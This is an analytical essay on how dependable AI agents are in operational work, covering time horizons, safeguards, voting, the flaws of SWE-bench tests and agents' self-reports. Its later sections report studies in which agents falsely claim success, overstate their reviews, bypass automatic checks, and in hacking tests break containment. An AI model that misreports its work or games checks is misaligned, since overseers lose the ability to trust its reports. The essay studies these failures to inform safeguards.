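An agent that does a job half the time is useful to someone who checks the result. Operational work needs a higher success rate, and progress there is less clear. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was a record 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was nearly eleven times as long as the 80% horizon, about twice the ratio Kwa and colleagues had found.

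Naam argues that the gap is far worse in real work. From figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's tasks, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He also finds that the length of task on which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates had predicted.

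Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and in a small test on its own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long an experienced researcher would take, that alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold, though it doesn't explain the slower growth.

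One possible explanation comes from OpenAI's own table, where the odds of success grew more on longer tasks than on shorter ones between March and October. This flattened the curve of success against task length, which lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one. Agents' occasional success on hard tasks may be improving faster than their reliability on easy ones. If that continued, the 50% horizon would become a steadily worse guide to dependability. However, the evidence is thin because it rests on four estimates that the choice of tasks may have distorted. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence against this in METR's data, where a single steepness for all models predicted results better than a separate one for each model on 11 of 12 measures.

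### Companies grading their own agents

Much of the evidence from real work comes from companies that sell agents. METR tried to get around this by examining Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks. It concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives one of the published figures, which comes from informal polls and interviews. Users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a productivity gain wouldn't show that the model is dependable.

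OpenAI's figures deserve more weight because many of them are unflattering. For example, OpenAI reports that its agents fail at three-quarters of one kind of programming, which a company trying only to impress its customers would be unlikely to publish. Bi and colleagues and METR, who are independent of the sellers, also found that newer models fail less. But they used tasks with known answers, so their results can't show how often agents fail unnoticed on a real service.

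### What would refute the optimists

If dependability comes with capability, a better model in an unchanged harness should fail less often at everything, including routine work that the old model usually got right. OpenAI's monthly figures could show whether this happens. If success on eight-hour tasks kept climbing for another year or two while agents still failed one 15-minute task in five, skill would be growing without dependability, as Rabanser and colleagues believe. A ceiling of 87% on root causes would also be evidence for their view if several more generations of models failed to exceed it and experienced engineers could solve the remaining cases.

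Hidden faults need a separate test. A researcher could ask successive models to write a nightly database backup script, without mentioning pipefail or trial restores, then change the database password and see which scripts raise an alarm. Each model would have to write hundreds of scripts, covering databases and failures that don't appear in the usual examples. If the share of scripts that failed silently stayed level from one generation to the next, the optimists would be wrong about the kind of failure that matters most in operations.

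## The case that dependability comes from the surrounding system

People who hold the engineering view expect agents to keep making mistakes, however good the models become. Banks run dependable services even though disks wear out, networks lose messages and tired engineers type the wrong command. Proponents of this view ask whether the system around an agent will block, contain or reverse its mistakes before they harm customers.

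### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann gave this idea a mathematical form in lectures at Caltech in January 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, a set of university slides by Leverentz and Thomas (2018), describes his model as a network of simple logic gates, each of which gives a wrong output with some probability. If the gates are reliable enough, duplicating them can make network errors very rare. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalls working on a similar problem with von Neumann as a consultant. His group assumed units that were right only slightly more than half the time, connected them through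 majority votes, and tried to prove that errors would fall exponentially as they added more units.

These results depend on the parts failing independently. The vote counter is also a part, so a counter that errs one time in a hundred limits the whole system to about 99% reliability. With agents, that is a reason to have a few lines of ordinary code, rather than another language model, count the votes or run the checks.

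Google's engineers took the same attitude to web services in the 2000s and called their practice site reliability engineering. They give each service an error budget and put much of their effort into noticing failures and recovering from them. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose counting an agent's bad decisions against such a budget and adjusting its freedom accordingly. An agent might begin the month releasing software alone, then need approval for each release once it has used most of the budget. This only works for bad decisions that somebody detects, so the failed backups in the earlier example would not have counted against the budget for five months.

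### The ordinary safeguards

Most of the safeguards that engineers would put around an agent already exist, because people make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent has to release a new version of an online shop's software that also changes the layout of the order database.

The agent's permissions should cover only that job, which is to alter one table and start the new version. It doesn't need to delete databases or change who has access, and if its login lacks those powers, any attempt to use them will fail with an error message. The database itself has to enforce this, because a line in the prompt that forbids deletion can't block the command. Pan, Hong and Xie similarly call for permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

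An agent that rehearses a change on a test copy of a database may afterwards send the clean-up command to the live database by mistake. Separate credentials limit this kind of error. If the agent holds only the test system's key until it finishes cleaning up, the live database rejects the command.

The new version should then receive a small share of real traffic, which engineers call a canary release. At 400 requests a second, a 1% share is 2,400 requests in ten minutes. If the new version fails on 2% of them, it produces 48 failures, compared with two or three for an old version that fails once in a thousand requests. A full release would have caused 4,800 failures in the same time.

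The slow query from the earlier example is harder to spot with a canary release. If both versions share the pool of 100 connections, the query ties up only about two of them when the new version handles 1% of traffic, and the pool doesn't run out until that share reaches about 44%. Raising the share in steps and comparing response times as well as errors would expose the problem. But no canary release would have caught the fault on Claude's servers that occurred only with exactly 22 images, because for weeks nobody sent that number.

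Automatic rollback starts when errors exceed a set limit, without waiting for a person to respond. It works only if the old version can still run, which a changed database layout can prevent. Engineers therefore add new columns first, keep the old ones until the new version has proved reliable, and delete them in a later release.

Agents often retry commands. If the network drops the reply to a command, the agent can't tell whether the command took effect, and sending it again may refund a customer twice. An operation is safe to repeat, or idempotent, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, an agent can safely repeat "set the number of servers to five", but repeating "add two servers" could add four. To make refunds safe to repeat, the system can attach a unique number to each request and ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

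Backups limit the damage when everything else fails, as long as the agent can't destroy them too. The agent's login should be able to add copies but not overwrite or delete them, and only a separate account should be able to delete them. In the earlier backup example, the script deleted the last good copy after thirty days. A store that kept one copy a month for a year would have left the company with data about five months old instead of no data.

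The last ordinary safeguard is to have a person approve irreversible steps, such as deleting the old columns. This helps only if that person examines the request.

Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one. Suppose one change in a hundred is bad, the rehearsal catches nine in ten of the bad ones, and the canary release catches nine in ten of the rest. Then one change in 10,000 is bad and gets past both. If the canary release misses every bad change that the rehearsal missed, it adds nothing, and the rate is one in 1,000.

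### Fast repair

Availability depends on how often a system fails and on how long each failure lasts:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, taken here as the time the system works before it next fails. MTTR is the mean time to repair. The table shows what happens when an agent's mistakes bring a service down.

| Working time between failures | Time to repair | Availability | Downtime per year |
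|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 hour | 99.0% | 87 hours |
| 100 hours | 1 minute | 99.98% | 1.5 hours |
| 6,000 hours | 1 hour | 99.98% | 1.5 hours |

Cutting rollback time from an hour to a minute reduces downtime as much as making the agent fail 60 times less often. That improvement is nearly two of Karpathy's nines of reliability, which took his team at Tesla several years, and a team may be able to get it by automating its rollback. This is the best argument for the engineering view because it shows how a mediocre agent can run a good service.

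But repair time includes the time it takes to notice the failure. Suppose the rollback takes a minute, but one failure in a hundred goes unnoticed for a week. The average repair time rises to 1.7 hours and availability falls to 98.3%, which is worse than fixing every failure in an hour without automatic rollback. So a team that has already automated its rollback will often gain more from better detection than from a faster rollback.

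The formula doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes the only copy of the orders, there is no finite repair time. Yet the shop may be taking new orders a minute later with an empty database, and its availability for the year would still be 99.98%. Sending money to a stranger or posting customer records in public wouldn't lower availability either, because the service never goes down.

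For actions that can't be undone, the relevant number is the chance that the mistake never happens. If an agent takes 1,000 potentially destructive steps a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something for good, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5% in a year and 39% in five. Rollback doesn't change these figures, but an engineer can lower them by giving the agent fewer such steps, requiring approval, or making the steps reversible. For example, a system can hide a deleted table for thirty days before erasing it, and a nightly backup limits the loss to a day's data at most. Where none of these is possible, engineering can do little, and dependability again rests on the judgement of the agent or of whoever approves its request.

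### Voting and shared causes

A team could also give the same job to several agents and act on the majority's answer. If each of three agents is right 90% of the time and they err independently, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

Now suppose half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous instruction. In 5% of cases, all three are wrong. In the other 95%, each errs independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time. Adding more agents barely helps, because they would also be wrong in the 5% of cases with a shared cause.

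| Agents voting | Errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95.0% |

Duplication works well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same conclusion doesn't follow for software, where the faults are in the design. All copies of a program contain the same faults, so engineers in the 1970s proposed having separate teams each write their own version.

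In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking radar points against 15 conditions, several of which involve awkward geometry. Every version passed 200 trial cases and was then run on a million random ones. The versions failed on the same cases so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, for that one problem. They later stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that independence was the only hypothesis they had tested, so the result does not show that voting among versions is useless.

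For decades, cost kept the method mostly within safety-critical systems, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

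Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average and a trio only 131 times, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the average for single programs, and any two sound programs outvote it. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because at least two of their programs shared the same fault. Voting gave little protection against shared faults.

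Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger set of programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They used 12 models and 224 contest problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. In the table above, three agents that share half their errors get 59%, so assuming that they share only half may be generous. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Programs were even more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest size allowed, which tests tend to miss.

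Combining models from different companies gives limited protection against errors, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. If newer models follow this pattern, gains in capability will make voting a less effective engineering safeguard, since better agents will make fewer mistakes but outvote a smaller share of them. Shared errors also weaken checks by one model on another's work. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves.

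### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move the stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs once in a thousand moves would almost certainly go wrong within the first ten thousand.

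MAKER gives every move to a fresh call of the model, which sees only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It asks for the same move several times until one answer leads all others by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and the wrong ones all agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting through all million moves. A lead of four raises that to 99%, because each vote added to the lead makes a wrong move 99 times less likely. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three, and the run had no errors. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to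 come from confused reasoning. Discarding them helped most on moves where the model kept repeating the same mistake, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Little of this carries over directly to live operations. The prompt contained a correct strategy, which nobody supplies on a live service. Every position had one right move that a program could compare exactly. The position also stayed the same while the votes came in, whereas the state of a live service changes as the agents deliberate.

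The more serious difference is that voting needs the right answer to be the most common one. Every time Palcuie saw a cache lost, Claude attributed it to rising demand, so a hundred copies of Claude would probably have voted to add servers. If an agent is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. Letting the agents argue might help, but the theory doesn't yet cover that case. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses when cross-checking makes a network of agents reliable, excludes debate because agents' messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong".

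MAKER suggests a method for the uniform parts of operational work, such as converting 10,000 configuration files to a new format. Agents can vote on each conversion before anything changes on the live system. But if one rule covers every file, an engineer would instead have an agent write a short program, test it and run it. A few lines of code can also solve the Towers of Hanoi.

### What firms do

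Firms that use agents have mostly limited what the agents can do rather than relying on voting. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use, both conducted between April and November 2025. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sandbox, with strict automated checks before any change reaches the live system.

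Several of the teams do operational work. One team's agent has read-only access, which it uses to investigate incidents, and it files bug reports for engineers. It works through simplified interfaces that hide the details of the production system. At another firm, the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. A third firm gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it.

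Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that teams get reliability more from system design than from advances in models. One team found that newer models could break a working agent, and kept old models running alongside the new ones, so upgrading the model may not be enough. However, the survey recorded how teams build agents and what problems they face, and did not measure how often the agents fail with and without these limits. The teams surveyed also had working agents, so the sample leaves out firms that built similar safeguards and gave up. A ten-step limit may also reflect how weak the models of 2025 were. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues expect the principles to remain valid after the percentages are out of date.

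In many of these systems, the main safeguard is a person. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate the agents, at 74%, compared with 42% for fixed rules. This supports the engineering view less than it seems to, because a system that needs an engineer to read every recommendation has not yet made the agent dependable on its own.

The fixed sequences may also do harm. Bi and colleagues found that agents with prescribed procedures were worse at finding the cause of an incident than agents that could look anywhere. Restricting what an agent may read or consider can stop it from finding the fault. The team with the read-only investigator seems right to restrict what the agent may change instead, which protects the service.

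In a later, less favorable assessment, Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 publicly documented deployments on their own five-level scale and put all of them in the lowest band. The scale gives higher scores for elaborate controls on groups of agents, and public descriptions often leave out a firm's internal checks, so the result is better evidence of what firms disclose than of how safe their deployments are.

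### Whether safeguards use up the gain

Safeguards can cancel out the work an agent saves, as critics often object, but this applies mainly to human review. Suppose a database change takes an engineer an hour by hand. If an agent prepares the change, the engineer checks it in 15 minutes, and one change in ten has to be redone by hand, the average is 21 minutes, a saving of about two-thirds. If a proper check takes 55 minutes, because the engineer has to reconstruct everything the agent considered, the average is 61 minutes, slightly longer than doing the work by hand.

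Automated safeguards take less staff time per job. If a team spends 200 hours building staged releases and automatic rollback, and makes 1,000 releases a year, that comes to 12 minutes a release in the first year and much less afterwards. A canary release may delay a change by an hour without taking an hour of anybody's time. Many teams need these tools for their human engineers anyway.

The survey suggests that some gain remains. Teams whose agents take minutes to respond told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues that the agents were still ten times faster than human workers, and that running costs were negligible next to the pay of the experts involved. Among builders who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. These are the opinions of people whose projects reached deployment, and an agent that prepares insurance requests quickly may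 not repair databases quickly. Keeping the agents under control also limited what they could do. A read-only agent can shorten an investigation, but a person still has to make the repair.

A harder objection is that an agent, unlike von Neumann's gates, can work around the system that is supposed to contain its errors. Pan, Hong and Xie cite tests of hacking ability in which agents broke through their containment and affected real systems, though the testers had weakened or switched off some ordinary safeguards. A more capable agent may be better at finding a forgotten password or a gap in its permissions, even when it is only trying to finish its job. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore need retesting with the next.

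A trial could separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the model. A team would run an older and a newer model on copies of the same busy service for several months, each with full safeguards and again with almost none, and count the failures that did lasting damage. If the older model with safeguards did far less damage than the newer one without them, the engineering view would be right to put money into safeguards first. If safeguards made little difference, that would be evidence against the view. This could happen if most of the harm came from mistakes that monitors missed or nobody could reverse.

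## Whether a passed test shows that the work is done

Canary releases, voting and automatic rollback all need a way to tell good work from bad, usually a test. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. If 500 tests pass, the program behaves as expected in those 500 situations. Any conclusion about other situations is an inference, and its reliability depends on how closely the tested situations resemble those the program will encounter in use.

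A pass can mislead because the test is too weak to catch a mistake, because the task differs from the real work, or because the agent satisfied the check without doing the work. A pass is also weaker evidence on jobs that the agent often gets wrong. Suppose a test accepts every correct change and one in five wrong changes. If an agent gets 90 of 100 changes right, 92 pass and 2 of those are wrong. If it gets only 30 right, 44 pass and 14 of those, nearly a third, are wrong.

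### Wrong work that passes

The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, taken from the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that engineers screened for fairness.

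Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The patches were written by three agents that scored between 53% and 62% on the benchmark, which runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

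The researchers then had a small language model write new tests to find cases where an agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. It found such cases for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not tell whether the other 51 were correct. From the 22 certain cases, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If the unclear ones were all wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

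One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a user turned automatic evaluation off, SymPy rejected ordinary points as having "imaginary coordinates". The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Like this one, half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. An agent on call could make the same kind of mistake by switching off an alarm that has gone off wrongly.

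Weaker agents' passing patches were wrong more often, as expected from the arithmetic above. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) studied an agent based on GPT-4 that scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and judged about 22% of its passing patches incorrect or incomplete. The two studies judged patches differently, so the comparison is rough.

### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, and most of these patches had passed. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR adjusted its estimate for this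 strictness.

This is far more than the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated, partly because maintainers also reject working code that is badly written. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Others were only long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and might have run for years without trouble. Poor style still matters in an ongoing job, because the next person or agent to change the code has to understand it.

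METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which suggests that this part of the gap may shrink. METR also found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the evidence disappeared when METR counted only the leading models.

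### Correct work that fails

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One test loaded a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs that the project's developers had fixed together, but the agent was told about only one.

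The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied only on the descriptions could hardly score above 84%. The audit was likely to find tests that are too strict, because it looked at tasks a model often failed. Tasks with tests that are too lax would rarely have been in the sample, because models tend to pass them. METR's maintainers found much less strictness in a small check of failed patches, where they would have accepted a patch on only 1 of 27 tasks. Both results can be true, since a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

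OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

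The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, at least 10% of the tasks must be broken ones that it passes. Some of those passes may come from lax tests, and some from the model guessing or remembering what a strict test requires. The score therefore contains errors in both directions, and adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it.

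### Tasks the model has seen before

Developers train models on public code, which includes the projects in SWE-bench. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the project's release notes. Such memory is of little use in a new incident, because nobody has published the answer.

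One way to reduce the problem is to keep adding tasks that are newer than the models. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) did this and found that the best agent solved only 19.25% of the new tasks, far below scores on the original benchmark. Agents did better on new tasks from the original SWE-bench projects (22.96%) than on tasks from other projects (18.89%), even though the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with a project seems to help even when the bug is new.

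The gap remained large as models improved. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench in February 2026 and 36% on the continuously updated version. Memorised answers probably explain only part of that difference, because the newer tasks may be harder and the two figures may come from different agents.

Raj and colleagues also tested agents on altered tasks whose requirements stayed the same. They reworded instructions, renamed variables in the code and reordered database columns. Agents that coped well with new wording were still easily disrupted by changes to the environment. This is discouraging for operations, because live systems differ from the copies agents practise on.

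### Right answers without the evidence

Some tests check only an agent's conclusion, which can be right even if the agent has not done the investigation to support it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents diagnose incidents. The researchers created 754 faults in two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-booking service, and recorded what an engineer would have seen with the usual diagnostic tools. Agents could query these records and had to name the faulty component and the type of fault. For each case, the researchers also listed the facts that would establish the diagnosis, allowing for different ways of finding them.

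On the online shop, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases but collected all the necessary evidence in only 39%. The figures for the train service were almost the same. In 33% of the shop cases its diagnosis was right and its evidence incomplete, so nearly half of its right answers lacked full support. (Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, quote an accuracy of 0.76 and an evidence rate of 0.38 from this benchmark, but its current version doesn't contain that pair of figures.)

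An agent may need the missing evidence to make the repair. In one case, the login service could not reach its database because its settings gave the wrong port, 34001. The agent saw the refused connections and correctly blamed the port, but never looked up which port the database was using, which was 3306. An agent that stopped there would know which setting to change but not the correct value.

The researchers checked by hand 100 diagnoses that were correct but incompletely supported, to see whether their list of necessary facts was too demanding. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other 5, it had reached the answer by a valid route that the list omitted.

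Experienced engineers also recognise faults from their symptoms, and they are often right to, because it saves time. But agents in this benchmark chose from a list of possible components and faults, which makes guessing easier than in a real incident. Guessing from symptoms also fails when two causes produce similar symptoms, as with the lost cache on Claude's servers.

The harness greatly affected how thorough the agents were. With the same model, GLM-5.1, replacing a simple loop with OpenAI's Codex raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 68% to 83% on the shop and from 38% to 81% on the train service. Accuracy rose by only 5 and 12 percentage points respectively, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the benefit. The gains support the engineering view.

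An agent can also reach the right verdict while getting the facts wrong. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that coding agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts.

### Reports of success on failed work

When no test exists, people often rely on the agent's own statement that it has finished. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani compared such statements with the actual state of the system in 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks. On a separate set of everyday-app tasks, the figure was 75.8% among agents that explicitly signal completion.

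These percentages are shares of failures, so the number of false claims also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent claims success in half its failures. If it succeeds 90% of the time, 5 of every 95 claims of success are false. If it succeeds half the time, a third of its claims of success are false. Even if it handled 1,000 deployments a year and succeeded in 99% of them, it would wrongly report success about five times a year.

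Having a second model read the record did not solve the problem. On the app tasks, the best model judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Advani found that judges took confident language, or a long, complicated series of actions, as a sign of success. False claims made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks, because agents said they were finished after very little exploration. The same may happen in routine operational jobs.

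Agents can also overstate in their reports how much they have checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing sets of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete reviews claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

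Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked agents to build or improve other agents, found that the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol described how its final program behaved on two test cases, although it had edited the program's file after last running it.

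Agents sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the work. According to Fu and colleagues, agents bypassed the checks in 10.2% of runs on a benchmark called SWE-Marathon. Making a check stricter may not prevent this if the agent can influence what the check reads.

### What a check has to observe

Optimists and engineers can reply that all this is a reason to write better tests. Software written by people also passes its tests and then fails in use, which is why firms invented canary releases. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected nearly a third of the human patches their projects had accepted. No study described here measured how often people's changes pass the same tests and later fail, so the figures don't show that agents are worse in this respect.

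Models can help improve the tests. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, generated the new tests that exposed differences in 29.6% of passing patches. But it compared each patch with a correct fix, which doesn't exist for most new work. Operations teams can often use the existing system instead, comparing a migrated database with the original, or a new version's responses with those of the version still running.

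A useful check observes the result that people need, under the conditions in which they need it. The table gives some examples.

| Job | Weak check | Check of function |
|---|---|---|
| Software release | The new version started | Customers' requests succeed at the usual rate and speed, including at the busiest hour |
| Database migration | The script finished without an error | The old and new data match, and every program that uses the data still works |
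| Certificate renewal | The new certificate is on the disk | An outside machine connects and receives the new certificate |
| Response to an alert | The alert stopped | Requests succeed again and the alert still goes off when they fail |

Evidence that work is done should come from something the agent cannot edit. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice to tie an agent's status reports to the record of its commands, the changes in its files and the state of the system. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's report can help with diagnosis but should not be relied on alone when the surrounding software can observe the state directly. In its experiment, which required agents to mark their own progress, 22.7% of runs ended because a marker was missing and 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. Relying on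 the agents' reports therefore stopped unfinished runs that might have succeeded.

A team also has to test the check, by confirming that it passes on a working system and fails on a broken one. The log in the backup example would have failed this test, because it read "success" either way. Fu and colleagues require each task's check to pass with a known repair and fail when the agent does nothing. They also check that repairs survive continued traffic and a restart.

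Even a good check covers only a limited period and set of conditions, so some checks have to keep running after the agent has finished.

To settle how much a pass is worth, researchers would have to track changes after release. Several firms could put changes by agents and by engineers on similar jobs through the same checks, release those that pass, and count the failures over the next six months. If the agents' changes failed more often, the sceptics would be right that a pass is weaker evidence for an agent than for a person. If newer models narrowed that gap under the same checks, the capability view would gain support. If better checks removed most of the later failures for both agents and people, the problem would lie mainly in the tests.

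## How success rates fall over repeated runs and long jobs

A check after one run says little about the next three hundred. Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The whole job then succeeds with probability

*p*^*n*

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step job without an error 37% of the time. By the same calculation, a nightly job that works 99.9% of the time has a 69% chance of running for a year without a failure.

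Small gains in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer jobs. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show this tenfold gain in length as a rise of less than one percentage point. The title of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) refers to this effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites that study among the few that score errors step by step or vary the length of the same task. Most benchmarks compare short tasks with different, longer ones.

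### Errors that the agent can repair

The formula assumes a single error ruins the job, but agents can sometimes notice and fix their errors. If an agent gets one step in 100 wrong and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time. If it fixes half of them, the job succeeds 61% of the time.

An agent's ability to fix its mistakes depends on the feedback it gets. Newer models repeat their mistakes less, but Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information. An agent can respond to a program that crashes, but the backup script in the earlier example logged "success" even though the file was empty, so the agent had no error message to act on.

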